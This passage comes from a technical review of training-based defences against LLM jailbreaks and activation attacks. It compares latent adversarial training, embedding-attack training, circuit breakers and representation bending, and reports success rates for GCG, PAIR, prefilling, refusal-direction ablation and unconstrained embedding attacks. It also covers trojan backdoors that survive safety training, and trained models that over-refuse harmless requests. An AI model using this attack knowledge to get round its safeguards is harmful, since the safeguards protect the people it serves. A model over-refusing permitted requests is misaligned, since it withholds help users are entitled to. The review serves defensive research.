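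Piras and colleagues' attack works less well in Italian and Chinese, which could mean that translating a request moves it relative to the refusal boundary. This is the clearest hint so far of an effect from translation.

### A learned stand-in for the worst paraphrase

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, measured how far paraphrasing a query moves an activation and tested whether that distance predicts worse answers. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 100 user queries, and people checked them. Llama 2 13B answered every version, and a reward model, trained to score the quality of replies, rated the answers. For some queries, the best answer scored twice as high as the worst.

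They recorded the last token's activation halfway through the model. The paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be further from the original query than two paraphrases typically were from each other. This comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases and a person's original query may be unlike any of them. Distances from the original to the other nine paraphrases would be a better baseline.

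Fu and Barez's second test does not have this problem. Across queries, the distance to the worst paraphrase had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in quality, so distance explains only about 13% of the variation in ranks. They call this distance a key indicator of the worst prompt, which seems too strong.

Finding the worst paraphrase in words is difficult, so they search for a perturbation δ to take its place. For each query x with a good answer y, let J₀ be the model's normal loss on y, and let J(δ) be the loss when δ is added to a middle layer. The search solves

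maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J₀| ≤ ε

This reverses the usual latent attack, which limits the size of δ and maximizes the loss. Here the search looks for the largest δ that keeps the good answer about as likely as before. The large δ is meant to imitate a distant paraphrase, and the constraint is meant to preserve the meaning. The search raises the weight on the constraint when δ violates it and lowers the weight otherwise. The model then trains to produce y with the final δ applied and held fixed. Fu and Barez call the method Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP).

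The constraint is a weak substitute for preserving meaning. Some directions have almost no effect on later layers, so δ can grow very long along them without changing the loss, even though the result would be far from the original query. The training curves are consistent with this, since δ kept growing at much the same rate however tight the constraint was. The goal is also in tension with the constraint, because a bad paraphrase is one that makes the good answer less likely, and the constraint rules out perturbations that make it much less likely.

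Fu and Barez compared LAP with ordinary fine-tuning by using GPT-4o-mini to judge how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's. The worst-case figures use the lowest-scoring answer for each query.

| Model | Worst case, fine-tuning | Worst case, LAP | Average, fine-tuning | Average, LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.44% | 1.99% | 15.39% | 15.48% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01% | 1.59% | 12.62% | 14.05% |
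| Llama 2 13B | 0.04% | 4.01% | 13.24% | 14.08% |

LAP was ahead in every comparison in the table and did little or no harm to general ability. But the gains are small, and with 100 queries, half a percentage point equals half a query. The Llama 2 results use only 40 queries. Simpler methods did better in the worst case on two of the models. On Llama 3, for example, training the model to give consistent answers to written paraphrases reached 3.09%.

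The paper gives LAP's worst-case rate on Llama 3 as 1.99% in one table and 4.98% in another, an unexplained difference that is larger than most of these gains. The results are therefore only weak evidence that a latent perturbation can replace a bad paraphrase in training. They also concern answer quality, so they don't show whether the method helps a model refuse reworded harmful requests.

### Following corrupted text through the layers

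*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of six kinds of text corruption on a model's output with their effects inside the model. The study used 300 passages of encyclopedia text, four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen 2.5 models. The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2 at a corruption rate of 30%. "Output change" is the share of the generated text that would need editing to turn one continuation into the other, and the loss is the average surprise per token.

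| Corruption | Output change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.9 |
| Random characters | 88% | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 80% | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 58% | 8.6 |
| Random words | 57% | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 42% | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 39% | 6.0 |

The two measures rank the corruptions differently, and Chan and colleagues warn against judging robustness by either one alone. The loss formula scores the corrupted text, so random tokens raise the loss partly because they are unpredictable. The 30% rate also isn't comparable across rows, because altering 30% of characters changes about 83% of five-letter words, whereas the synonym test replaces about 30% of words. Typos may therefore look worse than synonyms largely because they affect more words.

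The study compared activations inside the smallest GPT-2 using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar two sets of activations are in overall structure. Random characters and typos gave the lowest similarity to the activations on clean text, while similarity stayed comparatively high after shuffling. But typos change the number of tokens, so some of the low similarity comes from comparing activations for different words.

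Chan and colleagues also traced the damage to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They ran the model on corrupted text and replaced one head's output with its output on the clean text. The heads whose clean outputs helped most tended to be those that copy earlier tokens into the prediction, which is consistent with copying heads spreading the wrong tokens through the text. Heads with a large influence on everything might show the same pattern, but the association remained after the researchers controlled for layer and for the size of each head's weights.

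### Do natural shifts resemble attacks?

In one experiment, Chan and colleagues directly compared adversarial changes with accidental ones. They altered some positions in each passage with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, and put random tokens at the same positions in a second copy. When HotFlip could alter up to 5% of tokens, it raised the smallest GPT-2's loss by 1.5, while the random tokens raised it by 0.9. HotFlip also changed the output more than the random tokens did on all six models, and at the 30% rate it moved the smallest GPT-2's activations further from their original structure. The effect therefore depends on which tokens are substituted as well as how many. However, random tokens are a crude model of human error, and none of the texts were harmful requests.

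The comparison does not show whether the two kinds of change move activations in similar directions, and CKA cannot show this because it subtracts the average activation from each set before comparing them. If every activation moved by the same vector, the subtraction would remove the shift and the CKA score would indicate perfect similarity. Steering moves activations this way at the layer where the vector is added, so a large shift along the refusal direction might not affect the score.

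The size of natural shifts is almost as uncertain. Fu and Barez measured distances between paraphrases, but not the length of the shortest perturbation that would make the same model comply with a harmful request. Both measurements are needed to tell whether paraphrases stay within the limits that experimenters set for latent attacks.

The missing quantities would be fairly easy to measure on an open model. Researchers could misspell, reword and translate harmful requests, record the last token's activation for each version, and split its shift from the original request's activation into a part along the refusal direction and a remainder. They could then check whether the part along the refusal direction predicts which versions the model answers. Li and colleagues did a similar analysis for steering vectors, but none of the studies of rewording and typos described here did one for changes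 to text.

For now, a model's tolerance of typos is poor evidence that it would withstand an attack. A random shift in the activations must be much larger than a shift along the probe's direction w to change the probe's score by the same amount. A misspelled request could therefore move the activations much further than a successful attack does and still get a refusal.

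## Adversarial training with latent perturbations

Fu and Barez search for a perturbation that stands in for a paraphrase, then train the model to give the good answer with that perturbation still in place. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Jermyn proposed in 2022, does the same with perturbations that make the model misbehave. LAT appeals even to developers who only care about prompts, because searching activations takes less compute than searching prompts, but they need evidence that the robustness carries over from activations to prompts.

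### One training step

Split the model at the layer under attack. Let f(x) be the activations that request x produces at that layer, and let g be the rest of the model, which turns activations into a reply. With y for the desired reply, L for the loss and θ for the weights, LAT solves

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that δ is added to the input before f is applied. The adversary chooses δ to maximize the loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize that maximum.

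Suppose x asks for a phishing email and y is a refusal. The software runs the model up to the chosen layer and uses projected gradient descent to search for a damaging δ. If δ lowers the probability of the refusal's first word from 0.99 to 0.05, the loss on that word rises from 0.01 to 3.0. The optimiser then holds δ fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss. δ is then discarded, and the next search starts afresh against the updated model. Without δ, the optimiser would have had very little loss to reduce, so a model that already refuses plain requests learns little from more of them.

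The linear probe from earlier sections, φ(h) = w·h + b, illustrates the training objective. The worst perturbation of length ε is −εw, which lowers the score by ε, so the model still refuses under attack only if φ(f(x)) is greater than ε. In this simplified picture, LAT trains the model to keep a margin of ε between harmful requests and the boundary.

Training can produce that margin by moving the boundary until the model refuses everything, which makes the model useless. Most versions of the method therefore add a second loss on harmless requests, with no perturbation, to keep the model helpful. Training could also inflate the margin by making activations longer, because a perturbation of fixed size ε changes a longer vector proportionally less. Measuring activation lengths before and after training would show whether this happens.

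### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The adversary in the formula above is untargeted, meaning it makes the desired reply less likely without aiming for any particular replacement. This suits image classifiers, where every label but the right one is wrong. But a language model can fail to refuse in many more ways, including by producing gibberish, so an untargeted search may waste steps on states unlike any that a jailbreak produces.

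A targeted adversary pushes the model towards a particular bad reply. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, pair each harmful request with a refusal c and a harmful reply r. The two sides minimise mirror-image losses, with every probability computed while δ is in place:

attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

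defence loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

Targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs only the tokens of the request, because the attacker's loss and the defender's loss are computed on different replies to it. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

A targeted search requires the developer to know what the bad behaviour looks like, although not which prompts cause it. It also risks the answer-forcing described earlier. With a separate δ for every request, part of the perturbation may force the model to output r word by word, and resisting that is a different skill from resisting persuasion. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that universal perturbations would better target the mechanisms a model uses when it misbehaves, but they leave this to future work.

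### Training against failures nobody has found

Casper and colleagues used untargeted LAT to protect against unforeseen failures, not attackers with access to activations. In each experiment, they planted trojans in a model, trained it further on clean data, and tested it on the trojans and on kinds of attack that the clean training had not included. They compared latent perturbations with ordinary adversarial training and with random latent perturbations of the same length.

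Models usually lose some accuracy on normal inputs when they are made more robust, so they trained many versions with different values of ε and plotted robustness against accuracy on normal inputs. The versions that no other version beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. The figures below show how much more LAT increased the area under this frontier than ordinary adversarial training did, and are not gains in accuracy.

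| Task | Held-out attacks | Trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 68% | 68% (patch triggers), 1.5% (natural-feature triggers) |
| Text classification | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The striking image result comes from a comparison with a weak baseline. The test used 18 kinds of image attack that were absent from training, and ordinary adversarial training had made the classifier more vulnerable to them at most of the checkpoints. The latent perturbation also came very late in the network, after all the residual blocks of a ResNet-50, where only an averaging step and a final classifier remain. This is closer to perturbing a language model just before the unembedding than to perturbing its middle layers.

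For text classification, the model had to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and the held-out attacks were examples that humans had written to fool such a classifier. The "ordinary" adversarial training perturbed the embeddings, so the two methods applied their perturbations only a few layers apart. This may explain why the advantage was only 1%.

The text generation experiment is the most relevant to chat models, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Casper and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 desirable replies, 10,000 undesirable replies and eight trojans, which were keywords that each triggered a nonsense sentence. They then trained it on desirable replies only and checked whether the undesirable behaviour and the trojans faded. They did this with two datasets. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, no method removed the undesirable behaviour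 without also worsening the desirable behaviour, apparently because the two kinds of reply were so similar. On BeaverTails, a set of replies labelled harmless or harmful, LAT performed best. LAT was better than embedding perturbations at removing the trojans on the first dataset but worse on the second, even though the trojans were identical.

Under some settings and stopping points, the model became more likely to produce the trojan sentences than before the clean training. This happened with latent, embedding and random perturbations, so the problem isn't specific to LAT. All of these results are losses measured on fixed texts. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They found LAT less predictable and harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training.

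### Targeted attacks as training for jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the missing jailbreak tests. They started with refusal training, which uses no adversary and makes refusals more likely and harmful replies less likely. They then added adversarial perturbations to the embeddings and to four layers spread through the network. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until the attack succeeds. Prefilling starts the reply with compliant words, AutoPrompt and GCG search for token strings that make the model comply, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

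| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from refusal training, which uses no adversary. It accounts for 35 of the 42 points on prefilling. On PAIR, however, refusal training alone made the model slightly worse, while the adversarial version brought the attack success rate down to 3.3%. The Llama 3 results don't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version with embedding attacks only, and the model trained with both was the most robust on average.

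The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the grader. For the original Llama 2, the many-shot success rate was 20.8% with the StrongREJECT grader and 94.9% with HarmBench's. Sheshadri and colleagues also read replies by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" under StrongREJECT were false positives. They found similar trends with both graders, so the ranking of the defences is more reliable than any single percentage.

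The main competitor was R2D2, which uses GCG during training to search for attacks in real text. It needed over 700 times as many passes through the model as the latent version. Counting passes exaggerates the difference, because GCG can evaluate many candidates in parallel, but R2D2 still used about 36 times as many GPU hours. The latent version did as well or better on all but one measure.

The Llama 3 version lost 2.5 points on MMLU and almost nothing on the other two tests of ability. Prompts could still jailbreak it without any optimisation, including one framed as a question about a school history lesson.

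### Trojans and unlearned knowledge

The trojan test used five models from a public competition, each trained to answer harmfully whenever a secret keyword appeared. The defenders trained the models without using the keyword. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another, while the latent adversary pushed the model towards the harmful reply. A reward model then scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. These are the results for three of the five models.

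| Keyword | Original, keyword present | DPO, keyword present | DPO with LAT, keyword present | DPO with LAT, keyword absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone often left the trojan largely intact, and on one of the other two models it made the trojan stronger. With LAT, the scores rose sharply in every case. But the last two columns differ by more than a point in all three rows, so the keyword still has an effect and none of the trojans is completely gone.

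Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a hidden behaviour survives safety training. The trojans in their experiments made the model comply with ordinary harmful requests, which is the behaviour the adversary was optimised to elicit. A model trained to write subtly insecure code on a certain date would need a different target, and a developer who had never thought of that behaviour would have no reason to choose one.

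For unlearning, the adversary's perturbations made the forgotten text likely again while the model trained to suppress it. Zephyr 7B originally scored 62.5% on a multiple-choice exam in hazardous biology, where guessing would give 25%. An unlearning method called gradient ascent reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%. Retraining on just two examples, repeated for up to 20 steps, brought the model without LAT back to 63.0%, a complete recovery, and the one with LAT to 55.4%. Across all the methods tested, this retraining recovered 75% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 60% with it.

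### Training on embedding attacks alone

A simpler version of the defence perturbs only the embeddings. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) tests two such methods. CAT trains the model to refuse under a targeted embedding attack and mixes in ordinary chat data to keep the model useful. CAPO replaces the chat data with a preference loss that compares the model with its starting version, which discourages it from learning to refuse everything.

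They judged robustness on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request is worth 2.5 points. "Harmless answered" is the share of 40 innocent requests that the model didn't refuse. (The 99% cannot be exact, since one request in 40 is 2.5%.)

| Model and method | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100% → 100% |
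| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5% → 90% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% |

Robustness gained from training on embedding attacks transferred to text attacks. GCG's success rate fell on every model, though none had been trained on GCG suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues also ran a control that many papers in this area lack, training Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the same preference loss but no attack. The number of requests on which GCG succeeded changed by only one, up or down, so the improvement came from training against the attack, not from the preference loss alone.

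CAPO also took much less computation than R2D2. It used 20 passes through the model for each adversarial example, while R2D2 used 2,570. Over the full training, R2D2 needed 299 times as many passes as CAPO, partly because it attacked 64,000 examples and CAPO attacked about 23,000. Even 20 passes per example may be more than necessary, since a version of CAPO with a single attack step cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, slightly more than the ten-step version did.

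Xhonneux and colleagues also propose continuous attacks as a substitute for GCG that needs less compute when testing a model. They report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attack and the loss under GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075. A correlation of that size yields that p-value with just four data points, and all of them were versions of Gemma trained by the same method. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the two losses would compare across different models or defences.

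### Why a small perturbation protects against a long suffix

The transfer to GCG is hard to explain because the training perturbations were small. Xhonneux and colleagues limited each one to between 5% and 30% of the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model and method. If token embeddings are roughly perpendicular and close to average length, they are about 141% of that length apart, so even the largest permitted perturbation covers only about a fifth of the distance to another token. In that case, rounding the perturbed prompt to the nearest tokens would give back the original prompt.

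The relaxation argument can't explain this result. It implies good behaviour on every prompt inside the searched region, but here that region contains only one prompt. A prompt with a GCG suffix is outside it, because the suffix adds tokens at positions that the training never perturbed.

A larger margin might explain this. An embedding perturbation works by pushing later activations towards compliance, and a GCG suffix presumably has to do the same. If training moves the activations for harmful requests further from the boundary between refusal and compliance, the model would resist both attacks. The protection should then be weaker against attacks that change what the request appears to be about, because those change where the activations start instead of only pushing them from there. The results for Mistral fit this prediction, since PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent language,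 still succeeded on 77.5% of requests after CAT. The results for Zephyr don't, since PAIR succeeded on only 10%, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

One response is to move the starting point of the perturbation during training. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues proposed in 2025, first rewrites a harmful request with a text attack and then searches for a continuous perturbation around the rewritten version. This trains the model on prompts that are far apart and on perturbations close to each one.

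Each of these defences works only up to some perturbation size. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the size limit ε, the embedding attack drove the loss on the harmful reply to zero on all their models, whether or not they had been adversarially trained. An attacker who holds the weights has no reason to stay within ε, so the unlimited attacks that Schwinn and colleagues used would probably still work.

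### Refusing to tell a story

The most visible side effect is over-refusal, which Xhonneux and colleagues show is easy to miss in benchmark results. Tests of capability such as MMLU usually omit the markers that the chat format puts around a user's message, and without them a model that has learned to refuse in chat will answer normally. Robustness tests do use the chat format, so the same model can appear both safe and capable while refusing too many harmless requests to be useful in chat.

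R2D2's model did worst, answering only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests in chat, which included "Tell me a story". It would answer "Could you please tell me a story?", but it would just as readily help with a harmful request that began the same way. The harmful requests in its training data were nearly all commands, and the model seems to have learned to refuse commands.

CAT also makes models refuse harmless requests, though less often than R2D2 does. After CAT, Phi-3-mini answered 65% of the harmless requests, down from 97.5%. On 5,700 MMLU questions put in chat format, the original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308. Every refusal is a mistake, since these are exam questions. The gap between 217 and 308 is much smaller than the gap between 99% and 42.5% on the harmless requests, which suggests that R2D2 was especially likely to refuse those 40 requests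 because they were written to imitate HarmBench's commands.

Developers may care more about the loss of quality in ordinary conversation. MT-Bench scores fell on every model in the table, by 0.2 to 1.8 points out of 10. A drop of 1.8 is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to maintain utility. MMLU scores, by contrast, fell by less than 4 points on every model.

### Random noise in place of a search

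Gu and colleagues' defence, layer-wise adversarial patch training, uses the same random noise as their attack. It adds a random vector with the same norm as the activation at a layer where noise had stopped the model from refusing, then trains the model for only 20 steps to give its original reply despite the noise. The method doesn't search for the worst perturbation, so despite its name it is closer to the random-perturbation control in Casper and colleagues' experiments than to LAT.

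After training, they blend the trained weights with the original ones. They use the largest share of trained weights, up to half, that keeps the model's accuracy on a common-sense benchmark within 5 points of its original accuracy. The success rates below are averages over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours.

| Model | Share of trained weights | Before | After | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
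| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50% | 57% | 22% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 29% | 9% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 30% | 42% | 23% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 20% | 40% | 19% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 20% | 32% | 18% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 35% | 28% | 20% |

The method appears to work far better on some models than on others, but the blending explains much of the variation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved least, and its blend gave the trained weights only a one-tenth share because a larger share would have reduced accuracy too much. The table therefore shows how much robustness each model could gain without losing too much accuracy.

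The test used noise from the same distribution as the training noise, which is the easiest test of a defence. A stronger attack might get past it. Random noise barely moves an activation along any one direction, so the training does very little to prepare the model for a large push along the direction that matters most, which is what a gradient search would look for.

Gu and colleagues also tested plain harmful requests, with mixed results. On HEx-PHI, another list of such requests, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's compliance fell from 63% to 16%. On 420 AdvBench requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's compliance fell only from 45.5% to 44.5%. The initial 45.5% is odd because Zhang and colleagues measured 0.19% for Llama 3.1 8B on the full AdvBench list. The judge or the prompt format may explain the difference. A control trained on the same refusals without noise would show whether the noise contributed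 to Qwen's improvement.

### What LAT does to the refusal direction

A defence that strengthens refusal might also make refusal easier to locate in the model's activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) compares three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with Casper and colleagues' untargeted LAT. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones, took the difference in activations within each pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.

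| | Original | Embedding perturbations | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Second direction | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Refusals after ablating the model's own refusal direction | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated the refusal signal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread the signal across many. They conclude that a single vector therefore captures refusal better. But most of the change was in the second direction, whose share rose from 5% to 20%, while the first direction's share rose by only 5 points. Because the second direction now matters too, an attack that removes only one direction may not work better on this model.

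They also conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to ablation with its own vector. The evidence for this is weak in the comparison with the original model, because the difference between 20.4% and 16.9% is 18 requests out of 520 and the confidence intervals overlap. The evidence is much stronger in the comparison with the model trained on embedding perturbations, which refused more than twice as often as the LAT model after ablation. Both trained models had extra training that the original lacked. Each was also trained only once, so a different training run might have changed how the models ranked.

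When the vectors were swapped between models, the one from the LAT model suppressed refusals best in all three, including the two that had not been trained with LAT. Against the same vector, the LAT model was slightly more resistant than the other two. So LAT seems to have made the attack vector more effective without weakening the model itself. An attacker with the weights will naturally use the more effective vector. The result is what one would expect if LAT had made the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests cleaner, though Abbas and colleagues present it as a paradox.

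The 38.1% for embedding perturbations could mean that refusals are more robust, but ablation can also fail just because the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts have shifted relative to zero.

Refusal feature adversarial training, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2024, ablates the refusal direction while the model processes harmful requests and trains the model to refuse regardless. It recomputes the direction as the weights change. Ablation replaces the inner gradient search with a subtraction, which takes very little compute, but it trains the model against only one kind of attack. The model could learn to refuse under ablation by relying on other refusal directions, like those that Wollschläger and colleagues found, or merely by shifting its average activations. A test that used ablation alone would not show which had happened.

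### Choosing the layer and the size

All of these methods depend on settings that theory does not supply. Casper and colleagues write that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and that there is no principled way to pick the perturbation size. Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four evenly spaced layers by trial and error, searched for the size separately in every experiment, and needed extra ordinary training between adversarial steps to keep the process stable. When they tried to combine LAT with R2D2, training became unstable. In Xhonneux and colleagues' trials, one extreme setting of the size limit gave a Gemma model that scored zero on MMLU. (The main text and the appendix disagree about whether large or small perturbations cause the damage.)

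Developers can reasonably tune a defence against known jailbreaks by trial and error, because they can run the jailbreaks and see which settings work. Trial and error is poorly suited to LAT's original purpose, which was to defend against failures the developer hasn't discovered. Casper and colleagues chose their layers partly by how robust the resulting models were, but a developer worried about an undiscovered trojan can't measure robustness to it. The wrong settings can entrench the trojan, and nobody without the trigger would notice.

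## Training that redirects harmful representations

LAT trains a model to keep refusing while its activations are under attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced representation rerouting in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* to stop a model from writing a harmful answer even when an attack gets past its refusal. The name "circuit breakers" refers to the intended effect of cutting off a harmful reply partway through. Zou and colleagues argue that a harmful output has the same internal representation whatever attack produced it, so a defence that targets the representation does not need to anticipate the attack.

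### Two sets of text and two losses

The training uses a circuit-breaker set of harmful content and a retain set of ordinary conversations and other text on which the model should not change. For Llama 3, which already refused many harmful requests, Zou and colleagues added refusals to the retain set. They also removed the harmful requests from the circuit-breaker set and kept only the harmful answers. The training is meant to change the activations that occur after a refusal has failed, and if the requests were included, the activations would partly reflect the model's tendency to refuse.

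The original model stays frozen as a reference while training adjusts a copy. Write h₀(x) for the original model's activation on text x and h(x) for the copy's activation at the same layer and token. On harmful text, training minimises the rerouting loss

max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x)))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it gives no reward for turning further. On the retain set, training minimises the distance between the two activations:

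‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖

All the weight is on the rerouting loss at first, and it shifts gradually until the two losses count equally.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates and the original model represents a harmful sentence as (3, 4). Moving the copy's activation to (4, −3) brings the rerouting loss to zero, but so does moving it to (−4, 3) or (40, −30). The loss specifies a direction to avoid but not a destination. Zou and colleagues also tried training toward a fixed random direction, as in an earlier unlearning method called RMU, but that training failed to converge.

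### Why the reply breaks down

Neither loss trains the model to refuse harmful text. When a jailbreak gets a rerouted model to begin a harmful answer, the activations turn away from their old values, and later layers receive vectors unlike those they learned to process. Typical activations can lie far from zero, as Marshall and colleagues found, so they share a large common component. A vector at right angles to the old one has probably lost much of that component, along with whatever represented the harm. The model's next-token predictions then stop making sense, and each garbled token becomes part of the text it continues from.

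Zou and colleagues observed the change directly by supplying the first words of a harmful answer and comparing the two models' activations. The cosine similarity between them fell sharply while the rerouted model was still processing those words, before it generated anything. The activations' norms often grew much larger too, although neither loss was designed to cause this. Zou and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect the change and replace the reply with a message. They left steering harmful activations towards a refusal for later work.

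### The 2024 results

The original tests used HarmBench's requests and automatic judge, with manual checks. These are the attack success rates for plain requests, three prompt-based attacks, and attacks on embeddings and activations. The averages also cover four other tests.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
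| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The prefilling result best illustrates the method's purpose, because prefilling skips the point where a model would normally refuse. PAIR was the most successful prompt attack on both rerouted models. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1 points out of 10, but refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

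Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which did nearly as well as rerouting. They trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the original model's activations at every token and stops the reply if it detects harm. At a similar rate of false alarms, the average attack success rate over five tests on Mistral was 14.3% with the probe and 11.2% with rerouting. On Llama 3 it was 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with rerouting. The attacks were not designed to fool the probe, however, so this comparison overstates its robustness.

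### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

The rates for the embedding attack should have looked suspicious, because the attack placed no limit on how far the vectors could move, and experience in other areas of machine learning suggests that unlimited attacks of this kind should succeed every time. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made this point in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, published a month after the original paper, and repeated the test with a better search.

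They found that the original search was very sensitive to one of its settings. Even when the search made the model begin its reply agreeably, the model could go on to write meaningless filler, which the judge counted as a success for the defence. Correcting these problems raised the attack success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. When they judged 20 replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any reply succeeded, the rate reached 100% on both models.

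The 100% figure has the same weakness as Gu and colleagues' any-layer rate, because the attack gets many chances at each request. It also doesn't distinguish rerouted models from others, since the same procedure succeeded on every request to three models without the defence. The single-reply figures are more informative. Even the original, weaker attack succeeded on 92.1% and 80.4% of requests to the models before rerouting, so rerouting probably makes embedding attacks harder, but it protects far less than the first test suggested.

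The activation attack in the original tests was also too weak. It steered the model along a refusal vector and succeeded on only 6.2% of requests to the rerouted Mistral. In 2026, Piras and colleagues tested a rerouted Mistral 7B with four attacks:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG (prompt) | 0.60% |
| Simple adaptive attack (prompt) | 1.60% |
| Directional ablation | 8.80% |
| Additive attack past a probe's boundary | 83.02% |

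The same two prompt attacks succeeded on 81.76% and 90.56% of requests to a Mistral 7B model without the defence, although it was a newer version of the model. Rerouting therefore appears to have worked very well against them. Testing only with ablation would have suggested that it also worked against latent attacks.

Developers can catch some of these mistakes by checking that an attack gets stronger as they relax its limits. If the attack still fails with no limit on the perturbation, it is more likely that the search was poor than that the model is unbreakable.

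### Representation bending and other variants

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replace the angle with a distance. Let v_safe be the change in an activation on safe text, including refusals of harmful requests, and v_harm the change on harmful answers. The loss is

½‖v_safe‖ − α‖v_harm‖ − β · S + γ · K

where α, β and γ are weights. Minimising it keeps activations on safe text in place and pushes activations on harmful text as far away as possible. S is the average cosine similarity between activations on harmful requests, and rewarding it should make the model respond to all of them in the same way, ideally with a refusal. K measures how much the next-token probabilities change on safe text. Unlike the rerouting loss, the second term has no natural stopping point, so the other terms have to limit how far activations move.

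Representation bending cut the average success rate of eight attacks from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral 7B and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3 8B. The published rerouted models averaged 11.7% and 8.0%. Bending also seems to avoid a drawback of rerouting that did not show up in the 2024 tests. The published rerouted Llama 3 answered only 52.4% of harmless requests worded to resemble jailbreaks, compared with 92.0% for the original model and 89.2% after bending. But a rerouted version that Yousefpour and colleagues trained also answered 89.2%, so the drawback depends on the training data or settings and not just on the method.

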